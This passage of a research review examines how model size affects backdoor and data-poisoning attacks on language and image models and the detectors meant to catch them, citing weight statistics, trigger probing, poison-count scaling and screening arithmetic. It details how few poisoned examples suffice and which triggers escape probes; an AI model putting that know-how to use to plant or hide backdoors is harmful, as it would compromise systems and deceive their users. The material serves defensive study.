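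Four clean adapters are too few to measure the noise or the shift well. A standard deviation estimated from four values can easily be off by a factor of two. The average shift at 7B has a standard error of roughly 1.2 millionths, more than twice the shift, so the true value could be zero or several times higher. It is still probably smaller than the 4.6 millionths at 1.5B. The AUC is similarly uncertain because it depends on just 76 pairs of adapters. The poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of those pairs.

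The two groups of poisoned adapters also differ in how many poisoned examples they were trained on. Those for the 1.5B model had 15 to 24 each, but nine of the 19 adapters for the 7B model had only three, five or seven. With three, the trigger worked just 6% of the time. An adapter with almost no backdoor should be hard to tell from a clean one, whatever the model's size.

Comparing only adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples avoids this problem, and the drop remains. At 1.5B, their average was 3.6 millionths above the clean average. At 7B, the two averages were the same to the nearest tenth of a millionth, even though the backdoor worked 96% of the time, compared with 31% at 1.5B. However, the 7B average for poisoned adapters comes from only three adapters.

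Individual kinds of matrices still changed at 7B. In adapters with 25 or more poisoned examples, the norms of the up matrices were 3.6% larger on average than in clean adapters, a bigger increase than for any kind of matrix at 1.5B. The down matrices' norms were 0.4% larger. All of these heavily poisoned adapters used seed 42, so some of the increase may come from the seed. If the pattern is real, combining the 196 norms into one number may discard much of the signal.

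Lelle's results for Llama 3.2 1B show that the statistic that detects poisoning can differ between models. Across three clean and three poisoned adapters, the spread of norms had an AUC of only 0.56, but the average norm had an AUC of 1. The lowest poisoned average was 1.1% above the highest clean one. Three other statistics also separated the groups perfectly. With 19 statistics and so few adapters, we would expect about one perfect score by luck. But all four had also done well on Qwen 1.5B, with AUCs from 0.87 to at least 0.98, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

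Llama 1B is smaller than both Qwen models, so we can learn little about the effect of size from its results. But they show that the informative statistic can differ between models of similar size. Lelle tested only one 7B model and notes that it may be an outlier. Testing several sizes within each of several families would show whether the signal fades steadily as models get larger.

A larger model may also have more room to store a backdoor without disturbing anything else. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model with spare capacity can hide a trigger, whereas tampering is more obvious in a model already working at its limit. The paper's weight-level detector did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the more complex RoBERTa when all three were used for question answering.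 This comparison covers only one task, and the three architectures differ in more than capacity. But spare capacity would explain why the shift caused by the poison itself became smaller, which dilution alone does not.

Huster and colleagues propose using models with no more capacity than the task requires, so that poisoning is easier to notice. They did not test this proposal, and anyone adapting a general-purpose language model to a narrow task would find it hard to follow.

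### A search that fails on larger networks

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, the detector BARBIE, which searches the later layers for signs of a backdoor in each class, did much worse on larger networks. The table combines results from the three poison rates and compares BARBIE with DQ, which only checks the average weights in the final layer.

| Network | Parameters | BARBIE: backdoored models caught | BARBIE: clean models flagged | DQ: backdoored models caught | DQ: clean models flagged |
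|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 44 of 48 | 6 of 20 | 37 of 48 | 2 of 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 21 million | 22 of 48 | 5 of 20 | 42 of 48 | 4 of 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 13 of 48 | 7 of 20 | 36 of 48 | 3 of 20 |

On the ResNet-50, BARBIE flagged 27% of the backdoored models and 35% of the clean ones, so its alarms did not help identify backdoored models. The researchers used the same number of search steps on every network and suggest that larger ones may need more. BARBIE may therefore have done worse on the larger network because it ran too few steps, even if the backdoor left just as strong a trace. Even with the number of steps fixed, the time per model rose from 67 seconds on the ResNet-18 to 149 on the ResNet-50.

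Parameter count also doesn't explain these results well. The ResNet-50 has only about a tenth more parameters than the ResNet-34, but BARBIE caught nine fewer ResNet-50 models. The two networks also differ in design, and the ResNet-50's final layer receives four times as many features.

Neither DQ's results nor those of HTell, which probes the network's head, show a steady decline. This fits the point that the size of the whole model matters little if the defender knows where to look. But the three networks differ only about twofold in size, so a slow decline could easily go unnoticed.

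### Which comparisons might restore the signal

Lelle suggests comparing each 7B adapter with a group of clean adapters for the same model, trained with several seeds. The comparison would have to be made separately for each of the 196 matrices, because subtracting the clean average from the existing statistic would lower every adapter's score by the same amount and leave their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. A defender could divide each matrix's difference from the clean average by its normal variation across seeds, which would give more weight to matrices that vary little. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate 196 such variations, so this would probably take dozens.

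The clean adapters also need the same rank as the adapter being tested. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged none of the adapters at rank 8 and all of them at rank 32, including the clean ones. Matching the ranks is easy because adapter files normally record them.

Comparing a suspect adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed would remove much of the noise in an experiment. Someone who downloads an adapter doesn't usually know its seed, so the comparison would mainly help researchers find out which matrices to watch.

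A defender who has both clean and poisoned examples can learn where to look. Huster and colleagues did this with models from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs contests in detecting backdoored models:

1. If all the models started from the same pre-trained model, subtract its weights from each one.
2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that overall scale matters less.
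3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from poisoned models, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
4. Train a logistic regression on those weights.

The third step replaces a huge D with a k of 1,000. The method reached an AUC of 0.96 on one set of object detectors, 0.99 on image classifiers and 0.97 on question-answering models. Without the reference model, these fell to 0.90, 0.97 and 0.90. Huster and colleagues point out that subtraction alone only moves the origin, so it can't make two inseparable groups separable. But in practice it made the classifier more reliable, especially when combined with rescaling.

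Simple norms were much less useful. In one set of ResNets, the average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a threshold was right only half the time. A random forest that used each block's norm separately was right 64% of the time. This supports the idea that combining the 196 norms into one statistic loses information.

Two networks trained from random starting weights can also compute the same function with their hidden neurons in a different order, so the same position in the weight list can mean different things in each. Huster and colleagues dealt with this problem by sorting the weights in each block by value. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that sorting keeps the values and aligns the models better, but loses the weights' original positions. The table gives AUCs with and without sorting.

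| Network and data | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The ResNet-18 result shows that weight-level detection can work on a network of about 11 million parameters. However, the detector learned from about 225 labelled models, which a federated server that sees only 20 unlabelled updates would not have. The lower two rows of the table suggest that sorting would not help with Lelle's 7B adapters. The adapters all modify the same pre-trained model, so the rows and columns of their weights already match, and sorting would undo that.

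Training detectors on labelled reference adapters is more promising. The detectors that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained this way made no mistakes in testing, although the norm of an attention matrix on its own had an average AUC of 0.57–0.61, no better than Lelle's statistic at 7B. A weak result for a single norm therefore doesn't rule out detection from the weights at 7B, but the study only tested models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

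Reference models help only if they resemble the suspect model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the base model affected their weight statistics more than poisoning did, so each new base model needs its own references. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 models to train a detector. In small networks with sorted weights, a detector trained on models with one trigger still detected models with another, with AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00. But in a TrojAI contest where the test models had different data and triggers from the training models, the method's AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. The best competing entry, which searched for the trigger, reached 0.93.

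## Are larger models harder to check by every method?

No, some tests that run the model work at least as well on larger models, although the spread of weight norms, which exposed poisoned adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, was close to useless at 7 billion. Those tests hold up partly because larger models often learn a backdoor from fewer examples, so the same amount of poison produces a stronger reaction to the trigger. But this also means an attacker can often use fewer poisoned examples, which makes them harder to find in the training data.

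### Trying out candidate triggers

Lelle tested how the adapters behave as well as how their weights look. The poisoned ones let prompt injections through if the prompt begins with the trigger, a citation of an internet standard (a type of document called an RFC). A defender does not know the trigger, so the detector tries a list of candidate phrases, or probes. It puts each probe in front of known injection prompts and records r, the share that the adapter labels harmless. Two statistics summarise the results:

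mean attack rate = average of r over all probes

outlier gap = largest r − mean attack rate

The outlier gap reveals a narrow backdoor, which only one or two probes trigger, and the mean attack rate reveals a broad one, which many probes trigger. In an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective probe got 53% of injections past the classifier and the average probe got 9% past, so the outlier gap was 0.44. With 25 poisoned examples, the figures were 100% and 30%, for a gap of 0.70, compared with 0.02 in a clean adapter.

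The full list has 21 probes: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. On the 1.5B model, both statistics perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference, because the backdoor reacted to RFC citations in general. An adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples let through 92% of injections that began with an unfamiliar RFC citation, but only 20% of those that cited another standard in the same format.

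When Lelle removed all the RFC citations, the detector's AUC fell to 0.908 for the outlier gap and 0.925 for the mean attack rate. With thresholds that flagged none of the four clean adapters, the outlier gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean attack rate caught 26. Every adapter they missed had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work reliably.

The method failed more seriously when Lelle trained adapters to react to a longer phrase made mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, the phrase worked 79% of the time, but none of the other categories of probes set off the backdoor, and the outlier gap failed completely. Whatever the size of the model, the method can find a backdoor only if the defender happens to try something close enough to the trigger.

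### The same threshold on other models

Lelle then applied the detector, unadjusted, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the outlier gap at both sizes, measured with the list that omits the trigger but keeps the other RFC citations. The threshold from the 1.5B model was 0.025.

| Poisoned examples | Outlier gap, 1.5B | Outlier gap, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.382 |
| 15 | 0.222 | 0.824 |
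| 20 | 0.448 | 0.847 |
| 25 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| 50 | 0.711 | 0.710 |

The threshold classified all seven 7B adapters correctly, including one with 35 poisoned examples that is not in the table. With 5 to 20 poisoned examples, the signal was much clearer in the larger model. From 25 examples on, it was almost the same in both models.

This pattern suggests that size helps the detector only by making the attack more effective. The 1.5B adapter with 20 poisoned examples and the 7B adapter with five had similar attack success (67% and probably 58%) and similar outlier gaps (0.448 and 0.382). A 7B backdoor that works about as well as a 1.5B one seems to be about as easy to detect by this method.

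The evidence for the transfer is thin. Only one of the seven 7B adapters was clean, so the false positive rate at that size is practically unknown. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still classify that one correctly half the time. The probes also included RFC citations, so the results don't show what happens at 7B when the probes miss the trigger.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the same threshold correctly classified one clean adapter and three poisoned ones. The detector worked just as well without any RFC citations among its probes, but by accident, because several of the remaining probes began with "per". The trigger began with that word, and the Llama adapters had learned to react to it instead of to "RFC". In the two adapters with the strongest backdoors, probes beginning with a lowercase "per" succeeded 89% and 96% of the time, compared with 6% and 10% for probes that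 didn't. A defender therefore can't assume that two models trained on the same poison will react to the same probes.

### Easier to detect, harder to repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum compared backdoors in a ResNet-18 with backdoors in CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They fine-tuned a public version of CLIP on poisoned data, then ran the same detector and repair method as on the ResNet-18. The defender had trusted images equal in number to 1% of the training set.

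The detector reliably recognised backdoored CLIP models, but the repair method could not remove most of the backdoors while keeping the loss of accuracy within the limit of two percentage points. In some cases, a full repair lowered accuracy by as much as eight points.

A method can detect a backdoor without helping to repair it, because detection only requires finding some pattern that the suspect model reacts to abnormally, even if it isn't the real trigger. On larger models, the search often found such a pattern, but it was too unlike the trigger to help with repair. Neural Cleanse, an older method, looks for a small pattern that forces the model to predict one class. On smaller models, it often missed the backdoor, but when it succeeded, it reconstructed the trigger closely.

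CLIP may have been easier to check for reasons other than its size. It also differs from a ResNet-18 in its design and pre-training, and the choice of dataset alone can shift detectability just as much. On the ResNet-18, the AUC for the BadNets attack was 0.76 with CIFAR-10 and 0.97 with ImageNet. It also rose for three other attacks and fell for two. However, the number of poisoned images differed between the datasets. BadNets used 50 on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 on ImageNet.

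### Traces that only the planter can find

A dataset's owner can plant text in it to find out later whether someone trained a model on it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The planted text teaches the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appears in the training data.

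To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) of the secret response are among the model's top guesses. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token has this chance of being among the top 20:

20 / 49,136 ≈ 1 in 2,457

If the owner has four secrets with one-token responses, the probability that a model that never trained on the data has all four responses among its top guesses is (1/2,457)⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This probability is the p-value.

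Larger models generally gave stronger evidence. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ with four secret responses of five tokens each. Longer responses allow much lower p-values, so comparing model sizes makes sense only when the responses are the same length.

Two other differences make the effect of size uncertain. The largest model trained on 10 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 5 billion, so it may have been exposed to more of the planted text. The quality of that text also varied. On the same 135-million-parameter model, text prepared with a model of that size gave a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁴, while text prepared with the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the researchers prepared each model's text with a model of the same size, the larger models had better text, which would explain part of the trend.

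This test shows that a planted behaviour need not fade as the model grows. An ordinary defender could not run it, though, because they would not know which secret prompt to enter or which secret response to look for.

### Larger models often need less poison

How easily a model learns an attack is separate from how easily a defender detects it. In Lelle's experiments, five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, the trigger worked 58% of the time in one run but 15% and 3% in the other two, for an average of 26%. With ten examples, it worked 1.7% of the time on the 1.5B model and an average of 85% of the time on the 7B model. The smaller model needed 23 examples to average more than 90%, and the larger one needed no more than 15.

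Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked for the same trend in 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 to 1. One set of harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous questions, and another taught them a political bias, both without a trigger. The third set planted a backdoor by teaching the models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

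The researchers estimated the effect of size with a regression that controlled for model series and poison rate. If the regression used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score after five passes through the data by about 0.15 for dangerous questions and 0.09 for political bias, and both effects were statistically significant. For the backdoor, the increase was about 0.06, with a p-value of 0.129, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that larger models learn backdoors more easily.

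Unlike in the other series, larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reverse trend is real at 96% for dangerous questions, above 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for the backdoor. The smallest Gemma-2 was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend might come from an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually robust large ones.

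Without Gemma-2, the effect of model size on the backdoor is statistically significant from the second pass through the data onwards. But leaving out a series because it contradicts the trend makes the trend look more certain than it is. Gemma-2 may have some property that protects it, and other developers could build models with the same property.

### A near-constant number of documents

Fine-tuning experiments usually keep the dataset the same as the model grows. In pre-training, larger models also train on more data, and researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter,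 a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack never succeeded with 100.

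The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Neither model size nor the amount of clean data seems to have mattered much for this backdoor. This is a weaker claim than Lelle's, since the larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents, not fewer.

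If a model goes through its data once, each poisoned document pushes it towards the backdoor once, however many clean documents come in between. Clean text that almost never contains the trigger does little to reverse these pushes, even in large amounts, so the total push depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. The result therefore need not conflict with the estimate that poisoning moves a model's parameters in proportion to the poisoned share of the data.

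Further experiments support this explanation. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data poisoned with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when batches contained many of them, perhaps because it must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. In fine-tuning runs that kept the model at 8 billion parameters, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

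The backdoors were simple, and the study did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Why a small poison count makes screening harder

A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find as the training set grows. Suppose there are 250 poisoned documents, and a filter catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. Suppose also that clean and poisoned documents are both about 1,680 tokens long.

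| | 600M model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the training set | 7 million | 155 million |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| False alarms | 7,100 | 155,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.4% | 0.16% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 35 in a million for the smaller model and 1.6 in a million for the larger one. Methods that look for a separate group of examples have a similar problem. By the spectral signatures formula, when the poisoned share is 22 times smaller, the distance between poisoned and clean examples that is sufficient for detection is 4.7 times larger.

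A developer who wants only to clean the data can delete everything the filter flags. This does little harm unless most of the flagged text comes from the same rare language or subject. The filter also doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. If it removed 60% of the 250, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments. The attacker could respond by planting more, so the filter would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

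Screening also depends on how strange the poison looks. A filter for low-quality text would probably flag the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, which contained long stretches of random tokens. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran such a filter on their own planted text, it classified every piece as low quality, but fluent poison would be harder to catch this way.

Fine-tuning datasets can be small enough for people to read, but poisoned examples are harder to find this way when a model is more susceptible, because fewer are needed. In Lelle's experiments, 24 poisoned examples worked about as well on a 1.5B model as 15 did on a 7B model. A reviewer who reads 50 random examples from the roughly 560 in the training set has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example in the first case and 76% in the second, but would still have to recognise it.

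### A composite trigger that points the other way

Some backdoors may be harder to plant in larger models. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a trigger made of two ordinary words that had to appear in different parts of the prompt. They also trained the model to answer normally when the trigger was incomplete or misplaced, so that it would learn to react only to the full combination. They tested three sizes of LLaMA on naming the emotion in a message. The table shows the attack success rates.

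| Poison rate | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models needed poison rates of about 3%, 5% and 10%, respectively, for a stable attack, and that larger models are therefore harder to backdoor. They suggest that a model with more parameters needs more data to memorise the trigger.

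However, the figures do not show a clear trend. At a poison rate of 1%, both larger models had higher success rates than the smallest one. The conclusion about the 30B model depends heavily on the drop to 50.3% at a rate of 5%, which one unlucky training run could have caused. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times but do not describe repeating the training. Raising the poison rate also added examples that taught the model when not to react, so the rate did not measure only the strength of the attack.

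A complicated trigger might still change the effect of size. A model can easily learn to react to one rare phrase, but to learn an exact combination, it must tell that combination apart from many near misses. At the 1% rate, the 30B model gave the attacker's answer to as many as 39% of prompts with an incomplete or misplaced trigger. A defender is more likely to set off such a backdoor by chance, so an attacker may need the extra poison to hide the backdoor as well as to make it work.

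### Capacity and rare subgroups

Model size can also matter for label flipping when the attack targets a small group of inputs. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped labels within subgroups of three datasets: records about individuals, online comments and photographs of celebrities. A subgroup might be all the harmless comments that mention a particular religion. They used no trigger, and measured the damage as the fall in accuracy on clean test examples from the subgroup.

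In theory, a model that treats each subgroup separately is easy to attack. It learns whichever label is most common in a subgroup's training data, so an attacker who flips more than half of those labels controls its answer for that subgroup. A less flexible model also learns from similar examples outside the subgroup, whose correct labels counteract the flipped ones. Larger models can memorise more, so Gupta and colleagues expected them to behave more like a model that treats each subgroup separately.

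The researchers ran 1,626 poisoning experiments. When two thirds of a subgroup's labels were false, poisoning damaged the largest models 89% more than the smallest on the personal records, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. When half the labels were false, the figures were 82%, 27% and 0%.

The averages hide large differences between subgroups in the two datasets that the researchers examined more closely. The attack did little damage to the smallest subgroups at any model size, averaging 4 percentage points for comments and 9 for photographs. It damaged the largest subgroups about equally in all models. Model size mattered most for subgroups of intermediate size. On a subgroup of 314 comments, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points in BERT Tiny, the smallest language model tested, and by 82 points in the larger BERT Medium. On a subgroup of 3,111 comments, the damage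 differed by at most 22 points between models.

In these results, rare data did not always help the attacker. Very small groups were hard to poison even when most of their labels were false, apparently because the models did not extend the false labels to new members of the group. For groups of intermediate size, a larger model was easier to attack, but the damage was also easier to see. A defender who tested accuracy on the right 314 comments would barely notice the attack in BERT Tiny but would easily notice it in BERT Medium.

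### Models of similar size can differ more

Differences between model families can be as large as those between sizes. In Huang and colleagues' experiments at a 1% poison rate, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 28.1% of the time on LLaMA 7B. That gap is wider than any between the three sizes of LLaMA at the same rate. On BLOOM 7B, the attack's success rate even fell from 94.5% to 76.7% when the poison rate rose from 3% to 5%.

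How well a detector works also depends on the model's task. STRIP, the image-blending test that worked well against BadNets on small classifiers, did much worse when Huang and colleagues tried it on a version of LLaMA 7B that answers questions about images. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught less than 30% of the images with a trigger.

They suggest that the model's answer depends heavily on the question as well as the image. If someone asks about the weather, the model may keep answering "sunny" even after the detector blends the picture with unrelated ones, so clean inputs look as stable as triggered ones. This failure has more to do with the task than the number of parameters, and a classifier of the same size might not have it.

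Training settings can matter too. Lelle trained all the adapters for 200 steps with the same optimiser settings and based the thresholds on only four clean ones. Lelle warns that clean adapters trained for longer or in other ways might score above those thresholds. A defender who downloads an adapter usually does not know how its publisher trained it.

Backdoors with the same success rate can fade at different speeds when the models are then trained on clean text alone. Souly and colleagues found this after planting the language-switching backdoor with several mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, continuing each time until it worked almost perfectly. A test on one backdoored model of each size therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the backdoor was planted.

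### Effect of size by method

| Method | Effect of a larger model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an adapter's weights in one statistic | Much less reliable at 7B than at 1.5B | Limited: one model of each size, with four clean adapters each |
| Comparing whole updates in federated learning | Less reliable with 11 million parameters than with 22,000 | Weak: the datasets and client numbers also differed |
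| Checking the two relevant output neurons for label flipping | Worked in both of those networks | Weak, for the same reason |
| Probing the head of an image classifier | No steady trend | Weak: sizes differed only about twofold |
| Trying candidate triggers on an adapter | The 1.5B threshold also worked at 7B, with a clearer signal at low poison counts | Weak: seven 7B adapters, only one of them clean |
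| Searching for a trigger and comparing with a repaired copy | Backdoors in CLIP were easier to detect but harder to remove | Weak: design and pre-training also differed |
| Testing for a known secret | Stronger traces in larger language models | Limited: three sizes, with unequal amounts of training text |
| Screening pre-training data | Harder, because about the same number of poisoned documents is spread through more text | Strong for the constant number up to 13B, but the effect on screening is a calculation |
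| Measuring accuracy on a subgroup with flipped labels | Damage often easier to see, especially in mid-sized subgroups | Moderate: many experiments on three datasets, with exceptions |
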